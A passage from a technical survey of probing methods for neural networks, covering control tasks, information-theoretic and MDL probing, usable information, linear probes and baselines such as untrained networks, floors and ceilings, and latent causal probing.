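On the random network, prompting was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it learns little by itself. But its control accuracy on the trained network was 74.48%, the highest of the three methods, so it had the worst selectivity.

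Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. Control accuracy fell for all three methods when they switched the network to random weights, which should not happen if the assumption holds. For prompting, the drop may be partly because the prefix acts through the whole network, so randomizing the weights also disrupts the method. That can't explain the drop for ordinary probes, which are separate from the network. Control accuracy for the probe with hidden layers fell from 69.58% to 45.71%.

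As Hewitt and Liang argued, GPT-2 can't contain the control task's arbitrary tags. But a probe needs a word's identity to look up its tag, and the network's activations provide that identity. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how easily it can recognise words from the activations.

### The case for the most accurate probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the distinction between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that has learned the task. Their argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let $T$ be the tag, $S$ the sentence and $R$ the network's activations for that sentence. The entropy $H(T)$ is the average uncertainty about the tag, in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty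 that remains after observing $R$.

1. Probing should measure how much information $R$ holds about $T$, which is $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$.

2. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. If $p$ is the true distribution of tags given the activations and $q_\theta$ is the probe's, then the probe's expected loss is
$$H_{q_\theta}(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta).$$
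The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_{q_\theta}(T \mid R)$.

3. The lower the probe's loss, the closer this bound is to the truth. A researcher who restrains the probe will only underestimate the information. The best probe is therefore the one that does best at the task, however complex it is.

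4. By the data-processing inequality, computing on data can't add information: $I(T;f(S)) \le I(T;S)$ for any function $f$. The activations are a function of the sentence, so $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.

5. Two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from them. The sentence is then also a function of the activations, which gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$. The two quantities must be equal.

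The "decoding from the retina" argument already implied that no layer can hold more information about the input than the input itself. Pimentel and colleagues add that a layer will normally hold no less. Their proof doesn't depend on training, so it also covers a network with random weights, as long as different sentences give different activations. They accept that a perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language and nothing about the network.

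They also object to control tasks themselves. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging hard. The ideal solution is a lookup table that needs no training. Choosing probes for selectivity also favours those that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves memorising many words. They answer that the probe that mislabelled "Systems" was still more accurate overall, so the more selective probe would mislead a researcher more often.

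In place of a control task they propose a control function, which replaces the activation with something less informative and leaves the labels alone. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

$$\mathcal{G}(T, R, c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)).$$

Pimentel and colleagues' control functions replaced the activation with a vector that depends only on the word, so the gain measures what context adds. They tested the multilingual version of BERT, a transformer language model, on 11 languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best one. When the control used word vectors from fastText, a separate method that learns them for each language, BERT showed a gain on parts of speech in only 5 of the 11. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4%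 of the entropy. The largest gain was 8.8%, in Korean. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, which makes it a poor test of whether a network uses context. On grammatical dependencies, BERT showed a gain in all 11 languages, of at most about 12%.

In the other six languages the estimated gain on parts of speech was negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish. A true gain can't be negative, because the activation determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of fitting probes to finite data. A second control used a trainable vector for each word. Since this vector identifies the word, in theory it holds at least as much information as the fastText vector. Yet in English the best probe left 0.64 bits of uncertainty with it, compared with 0.39 for fastText. The experiment therefore partly measured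 how easily a probe can learn from a given kind of vector, which the theory doesn't cover.

### Are the two controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction using the same mathematics. They rewrite the probe's loss as

$$H_{q_\theta}(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q_\theta).$$

A probe's loss depends both on how informative the activations are and on how close the probe's probabilities are to the true ones, and the loss alone doesn't separate the two. For example, a loss of 0.5 bits could mean that the activations leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the variable and a poor probe adds 0.4, or that the activations leave 0.5 bits and the probe adds none.

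This ambiguity is real, but it differs slightly from the one that worried Hewitt and Liang. A small divergence means the probe has extracted nearly everything in the activations. In the toy Network 1, whose hidden layer holds only the bits $a$ and $b$, a flexible probe has zero divergence even though it has to compute the XOR itself.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that the control task and the control function are equivalent ways to select a probe. If a researcher scores both by cross-entropy, the error of each equals the probe's divergence on the real task minus its divergence on the control, up to constant terms. But they derive this by assuming that the control labels are independent of the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the labels depend on the word, which the activations encode, so a linear probe could score 71.2% on new text. The result therefore applies to an idealised control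 rather than the one Hewitt and Liang used.

The experimental support is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked probes with over 10,000 settings by selectivity and by gain, and report that the two rankings highly agree. The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They argue that these correlations are strong because they are similar to those between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. It seems more natural to conclude that all of these criteria rank probes quite differently. A researcher who selects a probe by one criterion can't assume that another would have selected the same probe.

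### Measuring effort

Pimentel and colleagues admit that a network might make information easier to extract without adding any. They recommend studying ease of extraction but do not define it.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, define it as the length of a message. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If Bob had her trained probe, she would need $-\sum_i \log_2 q_\theta(z_i \mid h_i)$ bits, which is the probe's total loss. But he doesn't have it, so the message must also convey the probe. Voita and Titov do this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights at limited precision, and the total length is

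$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_\theta(z_i \mid h_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the description length of the probe, and the second is the description length of the labels given the probe.

In the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends the labels in blocks, which end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_m = n$. After each block, she and Bob train identical probes on all the labels sent so far, and she uses that probe to encode the next block. If there are $K$ possible labels, the length is

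$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} \log_2 q_{\theta_j}(z_{t_j+1:t_{j+1}} \mid h_{t_j+1:t_{j+1}}).$$

The message is longer under the variational code if the probe is complicated, and longer under the online code if the probe needs many examples to learn the task.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe that has two hidden layers and low selectivity. ELMo's layer 0 contains word vectors that don't yet include any context.

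| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Message length, real tags | Message length, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbit | 267 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbit | 470 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kbit | 612 kbit |

These lengths are for the variational code, and the online code gave similar results. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags than on the real ones, but the message for the arbitrary tags was over 60% longer. On layer 1, the message for the arbitrary tags was more than five times as long as the one for the real tags. Training with the variational code also removes hidden units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 of the 1,000 units in its first hidden layer and 35 of the 1,000 in its second, while the probe for arbitrary tags kept 272 and 260.

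Message length was also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy on real tags was higher for layer 1 than for layer 2 with one random seed and lower with another, whereas message length clearly separated the layers. Of ten versions of the probe for layer 0, eight were more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but none had a shorter message for the control task.

Message length for real tags is shorter with layer 1 than with layer 2, although Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity in layer 2. Parts of speech take less effort to extract from layer 1, perhaps because word identity helps, but the difference in effort between real and arbitrary tags is larger in layer 2. Anyone claiming that one layer represents parts of speech better therefore needs to specify whether they mean less effort or a larger difference.

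### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information itself. They begin with a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that an observer is able to use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest expected loss that any model in the family can reach,

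$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

where $f[x](y)$ is the probability that the model $f$ gives to $y$ after seeing $x$. The usable information is the amount by which seeing $X$ reduces the uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible model, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, $\mathcal{V}$-information is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of $Y$. Up to that factor, the $R^2$ of a linear probe therefore measures the information available to an observer who can only do linear regression.

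In the toy networks, Z is 1 for half of the inputs, so an observer who sees nothing has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. All three hidden layers determine Z, so the mutual information is 1 bit in each network. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only linear probes that output a probability. On Network 1, the probe with the lowest loss ignores the input and always answers ½, so the usable information is 0 bits. (A linear probe could still get three of the four inputs right, but compared with always answering ½, its loss on the fourth would rise by at least as much as its total loss on the other three fell.) Networks 2 and 3 have a Z unit, and a linear probe that reads it can get its loss arbitrarily close to 0, so the usable information is 1 bit.

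Network 2 has therefore created a bit of usable information by computing Z. By the data-processing inequality, processing can't increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage. Their example is decrypting a message, which adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes the text far more useful to any realistic reader. On this definition, it makes sense again to ask which layer represents a variable, provided the researcher names the family of probes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) extends the definition to the usable information an activation adds beyond some other variable, so a researcher can discount a known shortcut.

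Usable information still assumes that the observer finds the best model in the family, however much data that takes. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) drops this assumption. It acknowledges that the 2020 argument described only the limit of unlimited data, where there is no point in using a trained network. Its measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the information an observer with stated prior beliefs can extract after $N$ labelled examples. It starts at zero and can become negative, because an observer with few examples may overfit. With very little data, the observer predicted worse using BERT's large activations than ignoring them. As $N$ grows, the measure approaches usable information for the observer's family of models, or full mutual information if that family includes the true distribution.

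Two of the researchers who had argued that bigger probes are better later defined ease of extraction, which they had left out of that argument. Their definition gives a learning curve instead of a single score, much like the online code of Voita and Titov.

### Why linear probes?

All of these measures require a choice of probes, and most researchers choose linear ones. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives the typical reason that a non-linear probe might solve the task by itself, so a linear one is a more faithful test of what the activation already encodes. The study also tried non-linear probes, which were more accurate but led to the same conclusions about how the models compare and how accuracy changes across layers.

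The other usual defence is that the network's own units also begin by computing weighted sums. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) goes further and argues that constraints in a network's architecture explain why linear methods succeed so often. For instance, applying a language model's final output matrix to its intermediate activations gives something close to a next-token distribution.

But the next layer contains many units, each followed by a non-linear step, so a network can use information that no linear probe can read. If Network 1 had another hidden layer, it could compute Z there. Even linear probes can memorise arbitrary tags when they have hundreds of dimensions, and Emneby and colleagues' least-squares probe found belief states in directions that had almost no effect on the output.

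Many researchers justify linear probes by citing the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. It distinguishes a strong version, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false, since some language models represent the days of the week as a circle and some represent numbers as a spiral. In a recurrent network trained to repeat sequences, the position of a token corresponded to layers nested like those of an onion.

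None of these examples refutes the weak version, because anyone can reply that a counterexample is not one of the features in question. The weak version therefore can't justify a linear probe in any particular case. Evidence for one feature doesn't carry over to another, even in the same model. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found a linear map from a country's activation to its capital's, but found none for companies and their chief executives. The linear relations tended to appear when the two names often occurred together in the training data.

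The best-known proofs of linear structure apply only to a network's last layer, where the output is by construction a linear function of the activation followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. But experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and there is no settled explanation for this.

Lee and colleagues propose to make each claim specific enough to fail. A feature $y$ is linearly represented in model $M$, at layer $l$, over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$, if some linear map predicts it with an expected loss no greater than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ stated in advance:

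$$\exists\, W, b: \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\ell\left(W h^{(l)}_M(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

They treat the claim that the network uses the feature as a separate claim, which requires an intervention to test. This definition is essentially that of an accessible variable, with every condition written out. Under it, linearity has to be tested, and the test should compare linear probes with non-linear ones. Lee and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than similar linear probes in several languages.

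A failed linear probe is therefore hard to interpret. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) observes that control tasks test only whether a probe's success can be trusted, and derives a threshold for when a failure is informative. A simpler precaution is to try a more flexible probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this on small networks where linear probes had scored poorly for one variable, and found that a probe with a hidden layer generally did even worse. This makes it less likely that the linear probes had missed a non-linear encoding.

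### Fitting the control to the shortcut

Hewitt and Liang designed their control for the most obvious shortcut in part-of-speech tagging, recognising the word. Other experiments have other shortcuts, so they need different controls. Some "probes" can hardly memorise anything. For example, the direction that detected the sleeper agent was only the difference between two averages, and the researchers never fitted it to the inputs it had to classify. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) argues that control tasks don't transfer unchanged to such directions. It tests them against both random labels and random directions, and judges each result against the spread of that control's scores.

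A control can also easily test less than Hewitt and Liang's did. *Refit the Probe* trained control probes after shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs. For a task in which the network tracks whether a count is odd or even, the real probes scored at least 99.97% and the controls stayed within 0.2 points of 50%. This rules out some errors, such as labels that are predictable from position. But shuffled labels follow no rule that a probe could apply to new sequences, so even a probe that could memorize an enormous number of labels would score near 50% on new sequences. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe lacks the capacity to learn the task by itself.

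Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted the control task to a shortcut based on position. They had two language models answer questions from 25 reasoning tasks by writing out their steps. They then took the activation at each token of this reasoning and patched it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, and used a linear probe to predict the label from the activation alone.

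For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 on held-out questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones do. A probe might therefore detect an activation's position in the reasoning and predict the usual success rate at that position, without detecting anything about the answer.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test this. In the origin control, they gave all activations at the same position one random label, just as Hewitt and Liang did for all occurrences of a word. A probe could learn these labels only by recognising the position. In the within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position kept its true success rate, but the labels no longer indicated which questions the activations recovered.

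| Labels | Average AUROC, LLaMA 3.1 8B | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.221 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.284 |

The origin control shows that a linear probe can recognise position to some extent. The within-position control is the more direct test, because it measures how well the probe can predict realistic labels using position as a shortcut. The probe scored 0.552 on this control, barely above chance, so position explains little of the real score of 0.836. The second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave similar averages, with a real score of 0.796 and selectivities of 0.197 and 0.263. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, although it was only 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real score was also close to chance at 0.524.

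Neither control would expose a shortcut unrelated to position. Activations at certain words, such as those stating an intermediate result, might recover the answer more often regardless of where those words appeared. A probe could then score well by recognising the words, and both selectivities would still be high.

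## Separating what the network computed from what its input gives away

A probe can pass a control task and still reveal little about what the network computed. Suppose a probe predicts users' ages from a chatbot's activations, and the users in the data mention their grandchildren or their homework. The probe may only be detecting those words, and a control task with random ages would not expose this. A program that counts words could predict age from the same text without the chatbot. Before concluding that the network computed a variable, a researcher needs to know how well a simpler method can predict it from the same input.

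### Untrained networks and simple features

One option is to probe a network with the same architecture but random weights. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) did this with recurrent networks, probing for parts of speech and for a finer set of 1,327 grammatical categories. The best trained network, a language model, beat the untrained one by only 3 percentage points on parts of speech and 8 on the finer categories. But when the probes had only 1% of the training examples, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and worse than giving each word its most common tag.

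Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe trained on many examples recognises the neighbouring words from the activations and memorises which tags go with them. This would work even on an untrained network, because a random network scrambles its input but keeps most of the information in it. Consistent with this, probes identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained network than from any trained one.

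*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotions in a dead fish.) The test trains the same kind of probe on the real network and on $B$ copies with random weights. If $k$ of the copies score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

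The paper compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 random copies, so the lowest possible p-value was about 0.01. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack grammatical information, since much of it is already available from the word vectors at the input.

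*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an even smaller effect of training on probe scores, in a network that designs molecules. Linear probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and scores for the other properties differed by at most 0.036. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so it had learned something the probes didn't measure, and their scores were not evidence of learned chemistry.

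An untrained network shows whether training mattered to a probe's score, but not which features of the input the probe relied on. To find that out, a researcher can train a second probe on a few simple features, such as the identity of the word. Subtracting its score from the first probe's can mislead, however. If a layer encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love", it would score worse than word identity, even though it holds exactly the information that word identity lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore give one probe both the simple features $B$ and the activations $R$, and measure

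$$\text{score}(B, R) - \text{score}(B).$$

They applied conditional probing to ELMo, where it was unclear which layer represents parts of speech better. For coarse part-of-speech tags, ordinary subtraction showed that the first layer added 0.20 bits to what the word vectors provide and the second added 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the first layer's lead had come from word identity.

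### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A gain over simple features is still hard to interpret without knowing how large a gain was possible. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe score between two reference points. Let $T$ be the variable that the probe predicts, $I$ the network's full input, and $O$ some simple part or summary of the input that the researcher chooses. The floor is the best possible $R^2$ for predicting $T$ from $O$, and the ceiling is the best possible $R^2$ for predicting it from $I$:

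$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that remains in $T$ once $O$ is known. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the network computes its activations from $I$. A probe can score below the floor, because the network may discard some of the information in $O$. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe with score $R^2$ recovers is

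$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}.$$

A $U$ of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features allow, and a $U$ of 1 means it does as well as the full input allows.

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study $i$ reports an effect $x_i$ and a sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures the noise from its limited sample. The true effect also varies between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that the network never sees. The best estimate gives each study a weight of

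$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}.$$

For example, two studies with sampling variances of 0.1 and 1 get weights of 10 and 1 if $\tau^2$ is 0, but about 1.7 and 0.7 if $\tau^2$ is 0.5. A network that combines studies well therefore has to infer something about $\tau^2$ from the spread of the reported effects.

Garg's probes predicted the logarithm of the total weight, $\log \sum_i w_i$. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the reported effects. Garg could compute both exactly because Garg wrote the process that generated the data. Garg then applied the trained network to data in which sampling noise was the main source of variation.

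| | Data like the training data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The lower probe score on the shifted data doesn't by itself show that the network's representation degraded, because even an ideal predictor could reach only 0.47 on that data. The probe recovered $(0.40 - 0.09)/(0.47 - 0.09) = 0.82$ of the gap between the baseline and ideal scores, slightly more than the $(0.64 - 0.01)/(0.82 - 0.01) = 0.78$ it recovered before the shift.

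Headroom can shrink because the target depends less on the latent variable, which raises the floor, or because the input reveals less about the latent variable, which lowers the ceiling. Both happened here, because when $\sigma_i^2$ is large, $\tau^2$ matters less to the weights and sampling noise hides the differences between studies that would reveal $\tau^2$. In the table, the ceiling fell by 0.35 and the floor rose by only 0.08, so the second effect was much larger.

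The network's own estimates were much worse on the shifted data, where its error was 2.08 times that of an ideal predictor that knows $\tau^2$, compared with 1.03 times on familiar data. Some of this gap is unavoidable for a network that has to infer $\tau^2$. The rest could arise because the network fails to use information in its activations, and $U$ can't detect that failure.

Garg also repeated the analysis with linear predictors throughout. The gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which would again suggest that the representation had degraded, but the headroom had shrunk by about as much. With linear predictors the ceiling on familiar data was only 0.63, so the probe recovered 95% of the headroom instead of 78%. The network therefore looks almost perfect when compared with the best linear predictor, but clearly imperfect when compared with the best predictor of any kind.

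### Published probes against the text alone

Garg then re-examined several well-known claims about language models. Nobody can compute an exact floor or ceiling for real text, so Garg approximated both. Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can only make a positive $U$ too low, and estimated the floor by training ordinary classifiers and regressions on short sequences of letters or words from the input. These sequences contain nearly everything in the text, so the floor here measures what a simple method can learn from the probe's training examples without a language model's prior knowledge. A better method would raise the floor and lower $U$, so the values of $U$ are approximate.

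Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and works from Llama-2's activations at the end of each name. Garg's baseline for these probes predicts the same coordinates and dates from only the spelling of the name.

| Predicted from the name | Floor | Llama-2-7B: score | Llama-2-7B: headroom recovered | Llama-2-70B: score | Llama-2-70B: headroom recovered |
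|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 70% | 0.91 | 77% |
| Places, United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 63% | 0.86 | 75% |
| Places, New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | −17% | 0.36 | 4% |
| Dates, historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 46% | 0.83 | 58% |
| Dates, entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 75% | 0.89 | 86% |

The spelling of a place's name reveals a surprising amount about where in the world it is, but the probes recovered most of the remaining information. This is good evidence that Llama-2's activations carry geographical information learned in training. The New York results don't support the same conclusion. Many names there include a borough or a street number, and the larger model's score of 0.36 lies within the floor's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). The larger model may just be better at picking up such cues, although Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models may form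 maps of a city.

The last two rows show that a raw score means little without its floor. The probes on Llama-2-7B scored 0.79 on both, but recovered 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for entertainment. Probes with different scores can also recover similar shares of the headroom. In scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells, probes for one biological variable scored 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, so the probes recovered 57% and 52% of the headroom.

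Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. A text-only classifier was close to chance on most of their datasets, but it was 97–99% accurate on the two that compare numbers. A statement like "X is larger than Y" is more likely to be true when X is large, so a probe can succeed on those two datasets without any information about truth in general. Wording that helps on one dataset rarely helps on another, so transfer between datasets is a better test than accuracy on a single dataset.

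| Trained on | Tested on | Text only | Probe, Llama-2-13B | Probe, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain | Cities, negated | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The wording can't explain the first two results. But both probes were trained on pairs of opposites, and the probes trained on only one side of a pair did much worse. After training on "larger than" alone, the 13B probe got 93% of the "smaller than" statements wrong, and the text-only classifier got all of them wrong. The probe had probably learned the same cue as the classifier, that a large first number means "true", which is backwards for "smaller than".

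Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used transfer in the same way to test for moral judgement. The probes had to tell apart pairs such as lying to parents "to protect" a younger brother and lying "to humiliate" him. By design, one word decides the answer in each pair, and a classifier that only counted words reached 63% accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained probes on three types of pair, including pairs that differ in motive, and tested them on a fourth type that shared almost none of the deciding words. The probes still worked, so they were not just recognising particular words.

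Garg's clearest negative result concerns the example of the user's age. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen and colleagues probed Llama-2-Chat for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and reported accuracies of 94–98% as evidence that the model builds an internal picture of its user. Garg found that classifiers given only the text reached 92–98%, and that each probe's accuracy was within the margin of error of the matching classifier's. The model may still build such a picture, but the probes had almost no room to outperform the text-only classifiers, because the conversations were written by language models playing users and were meant to reveal the attribute. Testing for a picture of the user would need conversations whose wording gives less away.

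$U$ is also unstable when headroom is this small. For education, a second set of probes scored 93% against a floor of 97%, and this four-point difference produced a $U$ of −1.17. Garg recommends comparing the raw scores in such cases.

### How much depends on the chosen floor

All of these results depend on how the researcher measures what the input gives away. If Garg had used a pretrained language model to estimate the text-only floor, that model would presumably have located places about as well as the probes did, and $U$ would have been close to zero. The floor is informative only if the method used to estimate it is clearly simpler than the network.

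Garg advises researchers to choose the target, floor and ceiling before looking at any probe scores, and to report several floors of increasing richness when there is no obvious choice. In a network fine-tuned on chemical data, moving from the simplest of four floors to the richest lowered the share recovered for one property only slightly, from 71% to 69%. But the choice of floor made a large difference for some probes of the board in a network trained on Othello moves.

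Estimating a baseline also adds error. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to look for benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. The method corrects a probe's accuracy for surface differences between the suspect questions and a set of clean ones. Across re-estimates on different random splits of the data, the correction's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution used to judge significance. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

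### A baseline in which the actions mean something else

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) evaluate a probe by asking how well it would do if the training data had followed different rules, rather than by choosing simple features. They start from a causal model of the training data, which specifies the variables and the causal relations between them. They hypothesize that a language model trained on the data has learned to represent the causal model's latent variables.

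Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on a million short programs for a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The robot can move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker or pick one up. Each training example contains the starting grid, the final grid and the 6 to 10 actions that lead from one to the other. The states in between are the latent variables. Knowing them would help the network predict the next action. For example, if the robot is one square short of its final position, the last action is probably "move". After training, the network wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new pairs of grids. Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock after each action.

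Jin and Rinard call a latent value bound if every causal model that fits the training data agrees on it, and free if such models can disagree. The states after 6 to 10 actions are bound, because the training data includes programs of those lengths along with their final grids. The states after 1 to 5 actions, or after 11 to 15, are free. For example, in one causal model "put marker" might send the robot to a random square, and a "turn right" straight afterwards might bring it back, put down the marker and turn it. The state between the two actions would differ from the usual one, but the final grid would be the same.

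For the baseline, Jin and Rinard changed what the actions mean. "Turn right" now makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move, and "move" makes it turn right. Call the original rules $M$ and the new rules $M'$, and let $\text{acc}(A, B)$ be the accuracy of a probe for the robot's states under rules $B$, on a network trained on data that follow rules $A$. The contribution of the network's training is then

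$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M).$$

Measuring the second term directly would require training another language model on $M'$. Jin and Rinard avoid this by choosing new rules that are no harder than the old ones, in the sense that $\text{acc}(M, M') \ge \text{acc}(M', M)$. It follows that

$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M) \;\ge\; \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M').$$

The right-hand side needs only a second probe on the original network, trained to predict where the robot would be under the new rules. A probe that ran the program itself could learn either set of rules equally well. If the original rules are easier to probe for, the difference must come from the network's training.

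The condition on difficulty matters because a harder task could by itself lower the probe's accuracy. This may have happened in an earlier version of the experiment, where the same researchers also redefined the two marker actions as turns and so gave the robot more turns to track. They had also let the network see the final grid, which carries information about the original rules. In the new version, they showed it the starting grid twice instead.

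| States, probe with two hidden layers | Raw accuracy | Accuracy minus baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bound (after 6 to 10 actions) | about 51% | about 15% |
| Free (after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 actions) | about 58% | about 7% |

Raw probe accuracy is higher for free states than for bound ones, but the corrected scores are higher for bound states. On free states, the probe was about 51% accurate even for rules the network had never encountered. Many free states come after only a few actions, so the probe could probably compute them from the program. The corrected scores were positive for all the probes, including linear ones, and also when Jin and Rinard trained a probe on bound states and tested it on free ones. They conclude that the network had learned to represent the latent states.

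When Jin and Rinard used a different baseline that swapped only "turn left" and "turn right", the corrected scores were close to zero. They attribute this to the similarity of the two sets of labels, because the robot's path under the swapped rules is usually a mirror image of the original. If a network tracks the real path, the mirrored one is also easy to predict from it. Swapping "move" and "turn left" gave nearly the same scores as the main baseline.

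The corrected score is only a lower bound on the contribution of training, so null results, however many, are not evidence against the hypothesis that the network has learned the latent variable. One clearly positive result from a valid baseline is enough to support the hypothesis, but a researcher who tries many baselines has to allow for some positive results by chance.

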